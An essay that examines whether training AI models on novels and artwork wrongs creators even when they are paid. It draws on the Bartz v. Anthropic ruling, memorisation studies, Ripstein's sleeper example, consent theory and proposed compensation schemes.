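# Does Using Human Creative Work to Train AI Wrong Its Creators, Even When They Are Paid?

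## How a work becomes training data, and what a wrong without economic harm would be

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, pictures, music or video on request. Systems such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude or the image generator Midjourney get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model predicts or reproduces the patterns in a very large collection of examples. People made many of those examples, including novels, photographs, songs, newspaper articles and ordinary writing from the web.

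Many of those people object. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, an encyclopedia survey, Klenk (2025) lists concerns about consent, ownership and the extraction of value from people who receive little or nothing for it. Klenk adds that these concerns can be sharper when a model's output resembles the work it was trained on. Payment could in principle answer the objections that are about money, but others seem to be about something else. A novelist may say that a company should not have used her book and that paying her does not change this. Whether she is right depends partly on what the company did with the book, and partly on what it could mean to wrong her without making her poorer.

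### One novel's route into a model

Court records from one case describe unusually well how a work becomes training data. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for copyright infringement. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what the company had done with their books.

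Anthropic obtained Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* in two ways, neither of which Bartz authorised. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies of books from collections of pirated e-books, including three copies of the novel. From 2024 it also bought millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors removed the bindings from these books, including *The Lost Night*, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

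Anthropic kept everything in a central library, from which engineers picked sets of books for training. At least one work by each of the three authors went through every later stage. For each book they picked, the engineers made a working copy, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and repeated headers, then a "tokenised" copy. Tokens are short runs of characters, often a word or part of a word, and a fixed dictionary gives each one a number, so the tokenised copy is a long row of numbers. At the usual rate of 50 tokens to about 37 English words, a 90,000-word novel comes to roughly 120,000 tokens.

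The model is trained on that row. A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers, or trillions in some models, that set how strongly the parts of a network affect one another. As Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann explain in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and at each step the training program adjusts the weights so that they describe the training data slightly better.

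Suppose the novel contains the sentence "She put the kettle on and waited", and the model's input is the text up to "the". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If "kettle" gets a probability *p* of 0.02, the error is −ln *p*, or about 3.9. The program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. On a later pass "kettle" might get 0.03, which lowers the error to about 3.5. The program does this for all 120,000 or so positions in the novel, in batches mixed with text from other sources that runs to trillions of tokens.

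No single prediction matters much. The same weights have to serve every text, so what builds up in them is mostly statistical: which words keep company, how a line of dialogue tends to end. This was what Anthropic wanted from books. The judge found that the company valued works like Bartz's for their creative expression, and that it could have trained its models without any books at all, at greater cost. (Whether this differs morally from a young writer's reading is a separate dispute.)

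Image generators differ mainly in the task they are trained on. Many are diffusion models. Engineers add random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise, which lets it remove the noise. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

For most books, the finished model holds no text that anyone could open and read, though some passages do survive. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces that text in its output. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction. By convention they count only near-exact matches of at least 50 tokens, because a shorter match may be a stock phrase or may repeat words from the user's own request.

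In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and co-authors measured how much of 200 books had been memorised by 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had memorised little of most books, but two of Meta's models, the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, had memorised most of several books and a few of them entirely. The team recovered the first Harry Potter novel, more than 300 pages, almost word for word from Llama 3.1. Models that had probably never trained on a whole book could still reproduce passages from it, most likely because other sources repeat those passages.

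*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, made the stronger claim that extra training on one author's books could bring out as much as 85 to 90 per cent of a different copyrighted book. Cooper rejects that figure because the measure counts any run of five matching words, and the experimenters pooled matches from about 30,000 outputs per book, which together were about a hundred times the book's length. But Cooper accepts that the paper's longest runs, hundreds of words in a row, are real extraction. A model probably retains little recoverable text from an ordinary novel that few people quote, but nobody can know this about a particular novel and model without testing.

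In the Bartz case, the judge assumed without deciding that the models retained compressed copies of the books. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given such a copy to a user. The judge held that the training was "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. His ruling applies a statute, and a use that is lawful under it can still wrong someone, just as an unlawful use may wrong no one.

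### Harm, economic harm and wrong

To harm a person is to set back her interests, leaving her worse off than she would have been. In *Harm Principles*, a paper on the limits of coercive law, Edwards uses a similar idea, that whatever diminishes a person's prospects in life harms her. Economic harm is harm to income, jobs, bargaining position or the market for one's work. If readers turn to machine-written thrillers and a novelist's next advance shrinks, she has suffered economic harm. She might also lose the will to write, which is a harm too, though not directly an economic one.

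To wrong a person is to violate a duty you owe to her in particular. This gives her a complaint that a bystander lacks, even if she is no worse off. People are often harmed without being wronged. For example, a novelist loses sales when a rival publishes a better thriller in the same week, but the rival owes her no apology. It is harder to picture someone being wronged without being harmed.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your home while you are out, using tools that do not damage the lock, and naps in your bed. He has brought clean pyjamas, a hairnet and his own sheets, and he is too light to wear out the mattress. "By any ordinary understanding of harm," Ripstein writes in the stranger's voice, "I do you no harm." Yet the stranger has plainly done something to you that he had no right to do. Spena (2010) quotes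 the example in *Harmless Rapes?*, a paper on the same debate in criminal law.

Ripstein's explanation is that your home is yours to control, and the stranger used it without your permission. Under his sovereignty principle, the law may restrict conduct only to secure people's independence from one another. In later work he speaks instead of authority, your power to permit or forbid what others do with your body and property. As he puts it in a line Gardner quotes in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, "What you say goes simply because of your say-so." On this view, consent permits something that would otherwise breach a duty to you. If the stranger had asked and you had agreed, the same nap would have wronged nobody.

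Ripstein rejects the reply that naps like this would do harm if everybody took them, just as pouring a little waste into a river does damage once thousands of people do it. Limits on each release of a toxin prevent the harm that many releases would cause together, but his nap is not one of many small causes that combine into something serious. The same difference applies to training. One novel among millions changes a model very little, so if novelists lose income to the model, that loss comes from all the books together, like the pollution. A complaint modelled on the nap would apply to each book separately, and would be just as good if the developer had used only one.

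Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. Ripstein aimed it at John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. Edwards describes, without endorsing, an argument for such principles based on the premise that people have a grievance against you only if your conduct harms them or risks harming them. Anyone who accepts that premise must say that the homeowner has no grievance against the sleeper, which is hard to accept. Spena prefers to keep the harm principle and broaden the idea of harm to cover cases like this one. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, concludes that harm and interference with sovereignty are independent ideas and that a sound account of criminal law needs both. Even if Spena is right and the nap is a harm, it is not an economic one, so the novelist's complaint about trespass would still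 be different from a complaint about money.

Courts sometimes take Ripstein's side. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man walked onto another's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge saw no trespass, but the appeal court held that every unauthorised entry was a trespass, though the amount of damages might depend on what the man did there.

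Courts do not always protect owners from unauthorized use of their property. *Property and Projection*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, describes protesters and advertisers who project images onto other people's buildings. Two courts refused to help the owners, reasoning that light is intangible and that the projections had done the property no economic harm. Copying a novel for training resembles both the projections and Ripstein's example of the sleeper. The developer uses the novel without asking, as the sleeper used the bed, but the copying leaves the author's manuscript where it was, and she can go on selling the book while the developer trains on it. Ripstein's example therefore shows that a wrong without economic harm is possible, but not that training is such a wrong.

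### Payment as the test, and five cases

In real disputes, creators have usually been neither paid nor asked for permission, so it is hard to tell whether their complaint is about the money, the permission or both. Suppose a developer uses a novelist's book without permission but pays her the fee she could have bargained for beforehand, plus any income she later loses to the model's output. She is then no worse off financially. If she still has a good complaint, the original one was about more than money; otherwise, it was about money alone.

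The test works only if the payment is full, since a novelist who sends back a fifty-dollar cheque may be objecting to the amount. Even then, the test does not show whether what remains is a wrong of Ripstein's kind or some harm, such as distress, that the payment did not cover. The question is whether she still has a justified complaint, which does not depend on whether she feels aggrieved.

Five cases vary the money and the permission. In each of them the novelist, the novel and the method of training are the same.

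- **Case A.** The developer takes the novel without asking, trains on it and pays nothing.
- **Case B.** The developer takes the novel without asking and afterwards pays her in full. The settlement that the Bartz plaintiffs later reached with Anthropic has roughly this shape, whatever one thinks of the amount.
- **Case C.** Parliament passes a compulsory licence, a scheme under which any developer may train on any published book at a fair fixed rate. The novelist receives her money on time. She has no power to refuse.
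- **Case D.** The developer asks first and offers good money. She could turn it down and be no worse off, and she says yes. Real licensing deals come near this, though the signature on them is often a publisher's.
- **Case E.** A university group asks to use the novel in a model that it will give away and never sell. She agrees, and no money changes hands.

Case B adds money to case A and changes nothing else. Case C is harder to judge. Nobody breaks a rule, and the novelist can foresee the use, but she earns income from the book without the authority to decide how it is used, which Ripstein puts at the centre of ownership. Gardner's view could help defend the scheme. He thinks that an owner's authority needs a justification, that a good one lies in how well the property system works as a whole, and that the system may take some decisions away from owners when the stakes are too high. Case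 D gives the novelist that authority as well as the money. Case E removes the money but keeps her authority, so any objection to it must concern something other than pay or permission.

Philosophers, lawyers and creators have given four accounts of the wrong. The first is that creators lose income. The second is that using a work without its maker's consent is wrong in itself. The third is that a novel is something its author says to readers, and training misuses her speech. The fourth is that training treats the work as a commodity, which money or another item of the same kind could replace without loss. Different cases are likely to count as wrong under each account.

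| Where the wrong lies | A: no permission, no pay | B: no permission, full pay later | C: fair pay, no power to refuse | D: agreement and good pay | E: agreement, no pay, non-commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Yes | No | No, if the rate is fair | No | No |
| Missing consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Misused speech | Yes, if training uses the book as speech | As in A | As in A | Probably not | Probably not |
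| Commodification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |

The condition in the speech row matters because no one reads the text during training. If that means the developer never uses the novel as speech, someone who holds this view may have no objection even to case A. In case E, nobody has bought or sold anything, but the novel is still one interchangeable item among millions. Whether this counts as commodification is uncertain because people who worry about commodification disagree over whether the problem is the sale or the interchangeability.

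The entries for lost income in D and E apply only to the novelist who agreed. A model trained on her book with her consent can still draw readers away from other writers, whom nobody asked or paid.

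## The view that the wrong is economic and payment can settle it

The simplest account of the wrong is that developers owe creators money. On this view, a novelist has a complaint if a model trained on her book takes readers away from her, or if she wasn't paid what the use was worth, and paying her in full settles it.

Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting an owner. Under the stronger one, nobody may use the thing until the owner agrees to a price, so she can always refuse. Under the weaker one, anybody may use it but must then pay what a court or public body decides it is worth. People who hold the economic view think the weaker protection covers everything that matters morally when developers train on a book. They can still value the power to refuse, but only because a seller who can walk away gets a better price.

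### Why talk of dignity might be about money

Creators often describe the wrong in non-economic terms. The artist Karla Ortiz said of her images in training sets, "That data is my artwork, that's my life." The philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes her in *AI Art is Theft* (2024), which defends artists who protest against image generators.

Anyone who thinks the wrong is purely economic has to explain remarks like hers. The likeliest explanation is that people talk about respect when they earn little, cannot bargain and expect a machine to replace them. Some evidence supports this. Another artist whom Goetze quotes, Neimeister, compares developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat, and tells them, "you stole a portion of my income without consent." Neimeister mentions consent, but describes what was stolen as income. Nearly 10,000 writers put their names to *Don't Steal This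 Book*, which contains no other text. According to Tech Policy Press's *Copyright law wasn't built for the AI era*, the book represents what unchecked AI would do to authors' livelihoods.

Music offers a better test, because American songwriters have lived with a compulsory licence for more than a century. Once a song is out, anyone may record a cover version at a set rate, and the songwriter cannot refuse. If losing the power to refuse were a grave wrong in itself, we would expect songwriters to complain mostly about singers they dislike. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, music's rights holders complain instead that the licences keep them from getting the full market value of what they own. But many of those rights holders are companies, which have no dignity to injure, so their complaint may not show what songwriters themselves object to.

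A defender of the view might also suppose that developers had sent every novelist a million dollars, unasked. A few would have returned the money, but it is hard to imagine protests. Yet a lack of protest wouldn't show that no wrong was done, since people also drop complaints about assault when the settlement is large enough, and the assault was still wrong. An artist can be both poor and disrespected, and paying someone very little can be a way of showing disrespect. So the link between low pay and talk of dignity explains why creators speak as they do, but it doesn't prove them mistaken.

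### Evidence that the loss is real

The most careful evidence that writers stand to lose income comes from experiments by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Alice Munro, Kazuo Ishiguro and Ottessa Moshfegh. For each task, a writer received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a passage by that author. The writer then wrote 200 to 450 words on the same content in the author's style, for $75. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages.

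In one test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same job from the same instructions as the writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small, chosen set of texts. They bought e-books by 30 of the authors, all living, cut the books into passages, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. Then they trained a separate version for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. They held back the passage that the model would later have to imitate, and the model's imitation shared little wording with the original.

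The 28 writers and 131 college-educated readers in the United States and Britain then judged pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own passage. Three writers or five general readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

| Share of pairs in which judges preferred the AI passage | Instructions only | After fine-tuning |
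|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| General readers, on quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Trained writers, on closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| General readers, on closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

When the model was given only instructions, the trained writers preferred the human passage about five times in six. After the model had trained on an author's complete works, they usually preferred its passage. General readers had not shared the writers' initial preference for human prose.

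These were short passages imitating other writers' styles, and nobody measured what readers would buy. The general readers also agreed with one another only slightly about quality. But the fine-tuned model dates from 2024, so newer ones should do at least as well. A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), puts the cost of 100,000 words of raw machine text at $25 to $276, depending on how much text the fine-tuning uses. At $75 for 450 words, the human writers would cost almost $17,000 for the same length. The raw text needs an editor, but the savings leave a good deal of money to pay one.

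Illustrators already report losses. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that they got better pictures by adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, to their requests. Goetze reports that Rutkowski and others have since seen less interest in their commissioned work. AI has not had the same effect everywhere. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research on firms where it changed what creative staff did and hid their part in the product but did not replace them.

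A novelist loses sales when a rival writes a better thriller, so a proven loss does not by itself show that she was wronged. American lawyers disagree about whether it is different when the rival is an AI trained on her work. Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026) gives the abstract of an article on the split. The U.S. Copyright Office and a judge in a case against Meta proposed that such competition, or "market dilution", could count against a developer even when no output resembles a particular book. The judge in the Bartz case rejected the idea that copyright law recognises this kind of general competition as an injury.

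One reply is that the developer used the novelist's own work to compete with her. This is persuasive for fine-tuning. The model imitated Moshfegh better after training on her books, so she could trace part of any loss to that use. But in ordinary training, any loss comes from millions of books together, so a novelist's lost income gives her no special complaint about the use of her own book. To support such a complaint, the economic view needs a further premise about what the developer took.

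### Goetze's argument that training steals labour

Goetze offers such a premise. The charge of theft cannot be literal, because nobody removed a painting from a wall. Plagiarism does not fit well either, since image generators seldom reproduce a particular picture. What developers steal, on Goetze's account, is creative labour. The argument adapts John Locke's seventeenth-century theory of property:

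1. Each person owns herself, and therefore owns her labour.
2. When she works on materials that she has a right to use, she mixes her labour with them and comes to own the result.
3. Making art is labour. Its materials are things nobody owns, such as language, ideas, stories and techniques, together with works whose copyright has run out.
4. So artists own the works they make.
5. Someone who bakes a cake with stolen grain has no right to the cake, however hard the baking was, because he had no right to the grain.
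6. Developers scraped billions of artists' works from the web and built models with them. They had no right to the works, and so no right to use them in this way.

Critics have long disputed step 2. Robert Nozick asked whether a man who pours his tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted his juice. Goetze sets such doubts aside and assumes that someone can give a workable account of mixing.

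A more pressing objection to step 5 is that the farmer no longer has his grain, whereas the illustrator still has her picture. Goetze answers that theft need not deprive the owner of anything. On this account, all kinds of art theft involve using something without the consent of the person who has a claim to it, which is a failure of respect. Artists who post work online expect other artists to learn from it, but Goetze argues that no such understanding covered companies gathering pictures by the billion. The argument now rests on consent, and some philosophers treat the lack of it as a ground for complaint in its own right.

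Whether payment cures the theft depends on why labour gives anyone a right to its product. Some readers of Locke stress his remark that labour involves "pains" which deserve a reward. On that reading, a fair fee gives the artist what she has earned, and the economic view is right. Goetze rejects that reading, arguing that self-ownership is the deeper idea in Locke and that people own what they make even when they enjoyed making it. If Goetze is right, a fee paid afterwards falls short because the artist had no say in whether to sell, like a farmer who wakes to find his wheat gone and the market price on the doorstep.

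Goetze also argues that royalties would leave a distributive injustice in place. Locke let people take from the commons only if they left "enough, and as good" for everyone else. Image generators don't use up pictures, but they work so fast and on such a scale that they are "suffocating the competition", which benefits large companies and harms people who were already struggling. The economic view can accommodate much of this objection by enlarging the payment. A royalty covers only the use of a work, while full payment in case B also covers the income that the novelist loses later.

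A generator competes just as hard with artists whose work was not used to train it. A scheme that compensated every artist it competes with would look more like social insurance against a new technology than payment for a theft. It also could not repair what Goetze calls the bases of self-respect, which artists lose when companies repeatedly take their work as though their wishes did not matter.

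### Agreement on unfair terms

A creator who agreed to the use of her work can't claim it was stolen, but she may still have a complaint, because people can be exploited by deals they agree to and benefit from. Suppose a driver breaks down at night on an empty road, and the only tow truck for miles charges her $2,000 for a $150 job. She agrees, and she is better off than if she had stayed in the car, but the truck's owner has still taken unfair advantage of her position.

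Goetze distinguishes labour theft from exploitation as Karl Marx described it. For Marx, workers sell their labour for less than its value because other people own the factories. Artists own their tools and weren't selling anything to AI developers, who took their work. Licensing makes the artists' situation more like that of Marx's workers. A novelist offered $50 for training rights knows that the developer will build the model without her if she refuses, and that it will compete with her either way. Refusing protects none of her income, so she may as well take the $50. Every other novelist can reason the same way, and they all end up selling their rights for much less than they could have got as a group.

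All of them have consented, and asking them again would change nothing. A better price would help, or a union that could refuse on everyone's behalf. The economic view is strong here because the wrong persists until the pay changes. This does not show that fair pay is enough without consent. A good deal may need both, as in case D.

### Three schemes and the power to refuse

Bansal (2026) writes in *AI is learning from creators' work* that an Australian parliamentary committee has backed payment for creators whose work trains AI. The three most developed proposals for paying creators differ most on whom developers must ask for permission.

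The economist Joshua Gans would let developers train on any work without asking, and creators could not keep theirs out. He published the plan in October 2026 as "Permission to Learn" in the *Network Law Review*, and Brinsa (2026) sets it out and criticises it in *Involuntary Credit*. Once a model was in use, creators whose losses passed a threshold could recover their lost profits, meaning the difference between what they earned and what they would probably have earned without the AI. Gans gives no figure for the threshold, but if it were $10,000, a novelist who would have earned $40,000 and instead earned $28,000 could claim $12,000. If she earned $31,000, she would have lost $9,000 and could claim nothing.

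The reasoning behind this is based on the cost of bargaining. A developer who needs permission for every work must find and bargain with each owner, and the search can cost more than the permission is worth. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) assumes that such negotiation is impossible and shows that settling payment afterwards can then produce more expected social welfare than the traditional alternatives. He also assumes that everyone can see each creator's loss once the AI is on the market. Brinsa's main objection is that in practice she would have to prove her loss, with experts she cannot afford, and Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed."

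The plan also pays less than case B does. It does not compensate small losses, and it gives nothing to a novelist whose book was useful to the developer but who lost no sales, although she could have charged a fee beforehand. Gans applies the same standard to himself. Several of his books were in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated titles that developers used for training, and he writes that he cannot tell from this whether a model cost him a sale.

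In *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, proposes a levy on companies that sell access to AI models in the European Union. They would pay a percentage of that revenue into a common fund, wherever they had trained the models. In return, creators would lose the opt-out that EU law now gives them for material on the open web. Anyone who wanted to keep a work out of training would have to put it behind a paywall or some other barrier, which would also shut out readers who will not pay or log in.

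A "learnright" would leave more control with owners. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a new exclusive right to license AI training, alongside the existing rights in copyright. As RightsTech describes the plan in *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, owners would register their works, and developers would need permission to train on anything registered. Pasquale, Malone and Ting expect that many people would not register work with little commercial value, so developers would not have to clear it. The case for letting owners refuse is mostly about sharing revenue, so a learnright also fits the economic view, with refusal as a bargaining tool.

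| Scheme | Can a creator refuse? | What brings payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gans | No | Proof of lost profits above a threshold |
| Open Future | Only by restricting access to the work | Commercial sale of access to models in the EU |
| Learnright | Yes, if she owns the copyright and has registered the work | A licence that the owner agrees to |

Economists tend to favour schemes that give creators no veto. A study published by the European Parliament (2025) found that a compulsory licence served welfare best under most of the assumptions it tested, partly because opt-outs leave developers with too little to train on. A December 2025 working paper from India's government proposes a similar scheme that would give rights holders a mandatory share of revenue, as Bot Populi explains in *Who pays for the commons*. Such studies add up everyone's gains and losses. A wrong to one novelist that left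 the total unchanged would not appear in them, so they cannot show whether she has a complaint.

Compulsory membership of a collecting society is a halfway arrangement. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* contrasts it with compulsory licences, which leave an author with only a claim for payment. Members lose their individual veto, but the society can still turn a developer down. That would be an improvement for the novelists offered $50, though it would not satisfy a member who objected to a deal the society had approved.

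### Who ends up with the money

Some critics doubt that a new right would help creators even financially. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes licensing requirements for training. It borrows Cory Doctorow's comparison that giving creators new rights is like giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. A novelist who needs a contract will sign over her training rights if the publisher insists.

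EFF's evidence comes from music. Google reportedly paid more than $400 million to a single label, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 per cent of the company. Yet labels often fail to pass such payments on, and artists rarely benefit from the shares. EFF expects the same from AI deals, and thinks the cost of these deals would keep small developers out of the market. It prefers stronger competition law and better protection for workers.

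This is a serious objection to the learnright, which belongs to copyright holders, who are often publishers. It has less force against Open Future's levy, because creators could not waive their claim and the fund would reserve a share for authors and performers. Anyone who cares only about what the creator receives might therefore prefer the levy, even though it takes away her veto. She can sell a right to refuse, and probably will if her bargaining position is weak, but she could not sign away her claim to the levy.

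Who controls the remedy also matters. American courts can award fixed sums per infringed work without proof of loss, and Gans would end these awards for copies made to train AI. Brinsa points out that this remedy got authors paid. Their $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic received final approval in July 2026.

### The five cases, and the novelist who would have said no

On the economic view, only case A of the five is a wrong, provided that the rate in case C is fair. In case E, the novelist lost only a fee she chose to give up. But other novelists may do worse in E than in D, because a free model can draw readers away more easily than one that charges. If the wrong is lost income, a non-commercial purpose doesn't make up for their loss.

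The economic view does not account for every injury. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers in their study after telling them which passages were machine-made. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise. Lost profits would not measure this harm. But a model trained only on the work of willing authors could harm a writer in the same way by outperforming her, so the harm does not show that anyone wronged her by using her books.

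Case C is harder because many artists object to training whether or not they are paid, as PYMNTS notes, and a compulsory licence gives them no choice. Why would a novelist who has been paid in full still have a complaint?

A novelist whose work is used to train AI at a rate fixed by law may suspect that the rate is too low, in which case her complaint is about money. But she might still object if Parliament set the rate at $3,000, more than most novelists would have asked, and paid promptly. She might have wanted $50,000, or have refused any sum because she does not want to help build a machine that writes novels. If full payment means the going rate, she has received it and still considers herself worse off. If it means whatever would make the deal worth it to *her*, no fixed rate can guarantee it, and the only way to find out her price is to ask. Full payment in this second sense therefore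 requires that she be able to refuse.

The best reply for defenders of this view is that a creator who is paid the going rate is owed nothing more, even if she still objects. Authors cannot choose their readers. A novelist may hate the thought of a particular politician enjoying her book, but he is free to buy it, and nobody owes her extra for her displeasure. Perhaps an AI developer that pays for her work is in the same position as the politician.

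Ripstein's sleeper makes this answer harder to accept. If he had left the price of a good hotel room on the pillow, the owner would still seem to have a complaint, although she had made a profit on a bed she was not using. The defender can rightly say that a bed is different from a book. But the owner lost no more from the nap than the novelist loses from the training, so the difference has to lie in something other than loss.

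## The view that using a work without consent is a wrong in itself

The homeowner can complain about Ripstein's sleeper because she never gave him permission. Many people would similarly say that a developer who trains on a novel without asking wrongs the novelist, and that paying the novelist afterwards doesn't change that.

### What consent does that payment cannot

To consent, in this sense, is to use a power to change what somebody else may do. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, gives the example of a haircut. You owe Healey a duty not to touch his hair. If he agrees to let you practise hairdressing on him, he cancels that duty, and you no longer wrong him by cutting his hair. He need not approve of the plan or like the result. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, adds that the decision is entirely up to the person who holds the power. That person may say yes for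 good reasons, for bad ones or on a whim.

Payment makes a person better off, but it does not by itself change other people's duties to them. Suppose the developer in case B trains on the novel in April and sends the novelist a generous cheque in September. If he had a duty to ask her first, he breached it in April, and he still wronged her even if she accepts the money and forgives him.

Some behaviour shows that a person would consent if asked, but does not amount to consenting. The philosopher A. John Simmons drew this distinction in 1976, and *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* summarises it. It is a reply to the developer who says that the novelist would certainly have agreed to such a sum. So in case B the developer wrongs even a novelist who admires AI, though her complaint is milder than that of a novelist who would have refused.

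Case C is less clear. Manson contrasts personal consent with "building consent", which an official grants after checking plans against the rules. A compulsory licence resembles building consent, because Parliament gives the AI developer permission regardless of the novelist's wishes.

Whether this wrongs her depends on where her authority comes from. If the law creates it, Parliament can limit it, as it does in setting how long copyright lasts, and she has lost nothing that was hers. If she has a moral claim to decide what happens to her novel, whatever the statute says, the licence overrides that claim. The state may have good reasons to override it. When the state forces a family out of their house to build a railway and pays them the full price, many people think it acts rightly, but the family still never chose to sell. Anyone who thinks case C is a wrong has to show that she has such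 a moral claim, and the definition of consent does not show this.

### Whether publishing already gave permission

The argument that training needs the author's consent has three steps:

1. A creator has some authority over her work, so some uses of it wrong her unless she permits them.
2. Publishing the work permits certain uses, and training is not one of them.
3. So a developer needs fresh permission to train on it, and wrongs her by going ahead without it.

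Few people reject the first step outright, since hardly anyone thinks a studio may film a living author's novel without asking, but the second step is harder to defend.

The best reason for this view is that publishing gives permission implicitly, so people have to infer its limits from what everyone understood at the time. Manson imagines a man who asks a woman for a kiss. She says yes, but he leaves and comes back twenty years later to claim it. She set no time limit, but nobody would think he still had her permission. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, similarly argues that someone who borrows a car for one errand may not use it for every journey. A novelist who published in 1998 invited people to read her book, lend it, quote it and argue about it, but nobody then understood publishing as permission to use the book to build a machine that writes novels.

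But many uses of a work need no permission from its author. A critic may attack a novel and a parodist may mock it. A scholar may run a program that counts how often the characters apologise, and a search engine may copy the whole text so that people can find a phrase in it. The novelist might hate the review, and an author writing in 1925 could not have foreseen a computer counting her words. So the complaint that an author never agreed to a use and could not have expected it applies to the word count as well as to training.

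Manson has an example that explains why the complaint fails. A patient lets a clinician take her blood, and the syringe turns out to have been made in Scotland. She did not know this, so she never agreed to a Scottish syringe. Still, she has no complaint, because nobody needs permission to use Scottish things. What needed her permission was the puncturing of her skin. In the same way, a reviewer does not rely on any permission that publishing gave. Reviewing was never the author's to forbid, and a notice on the copyright page banning hostile reviews would bind nobody. (The notices against AI training that some novelists now print have moral force only if training already needs permission.)

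Anyone who holds this view has to show that training is more like filming a novel than like reviewing one, not only that it is new. The copying does not show this, because a search engine also copies the whole text, and so does a scholar's program that counts the words in a printed book. The scholar's program is the stronger comparison, since website owners can ask search engines to stay away and by custom accept indexing if they don't. No such custom covers the scholar's program, yet the scholar wrongs nobody.

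A more promising difference is what each user makes from the book. The critic produces a judgement about the novel, the scholar produces a statistic, and the search engine produces a way to find it. The developer produces a system that writes fiction, and wants the novel for the qualities that make it good fiction. This resembles translating or filming a novel, which also uses an author's work to make more work of a similar kind, and most people think translators and filmmakers have to ask the author's permission.

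Training a model only partly resembles translating a novel. A translation contains the novel, whereas a model usually keeps little of it that anyone could recover. A good parody contains more than that, also competes for readers, and needs no permission. The case for asking permission is therefore strongest when a developer trains a model on one author's complete works so that it will write like her, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did, and weakest for a little-known novel among millions of other texts. Even in the strongest case, defenders of the argument have to explain why a young writer who studies novels in order to write them needs no permission.

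### Being made to contribute to something one thinks wrong

Some creators want the power to refuse because they think building these systems is wrong. In April 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox that this is the strongest case artists have, and RightsTech's *The real argument artists should be making against AI* reproduces the core of the argument. Samuel's premise is that the unchecked advance of AI, which experts can neither understand nor control, will do humanity more harm than good. Samuel concludes that developers who use artists' work force them to be complicit in that harm and cause them "moral injury", which people suffer when they feel forced to violate their own values.

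If a novelist's objection is that her work is helping to build something she thinks dangerous, paying her might make the problem worse, because she could feel more implicated.

Complicity usually requires some act of one's own, however. If a burglar steals a man's ladder and uses it to break into the house next door, the man is not an accomplice, however bad he feels. In cases A and B the novelist only wrote a book, so she is not guilty of anything, though her distress is a real harm. The argument is better if it drops the claim that she is complicit. She can still object that the developer used her work for a cause she rejects, just as the ladder's owner can object to the burglar's use of it.

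Even so, the moral injury argument directly covers only people who object to AI. A novelist who loves chatbots suffers no moral injury in case B. A defender can say that developers cannot tell who objects without asking, so respecting the objectors requires asking everybody. That gives the novelist a claim to be asked, but little to complain about if nobody asks.

In other parts of life, people also have to support things they think are wrong. A pacifist pays taxes that buy bombs, and most people think the state may collect those taxes. Case C is much like a tax, because an elected parliament takes something from each author for what it regards as the public good, and she can campaign and vote against it. In case B, a private company chose the project and took the work without permission. So the argument from conscience is stronger against B than against C.

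Conscription is a more awkward comparison for supporters of the compulsory licence. Many countries that conscript soldiers have excused pacifists from fighting, but almost none excuse them from the taxes that pay for the army, presumably because fighting is a more personal contribution than money. A novel is also more personal than a tax payment, though having it used for training is a much smaller burden than going to war. A compulsory licence that excused objectors would in effect be an opt-out scheme.

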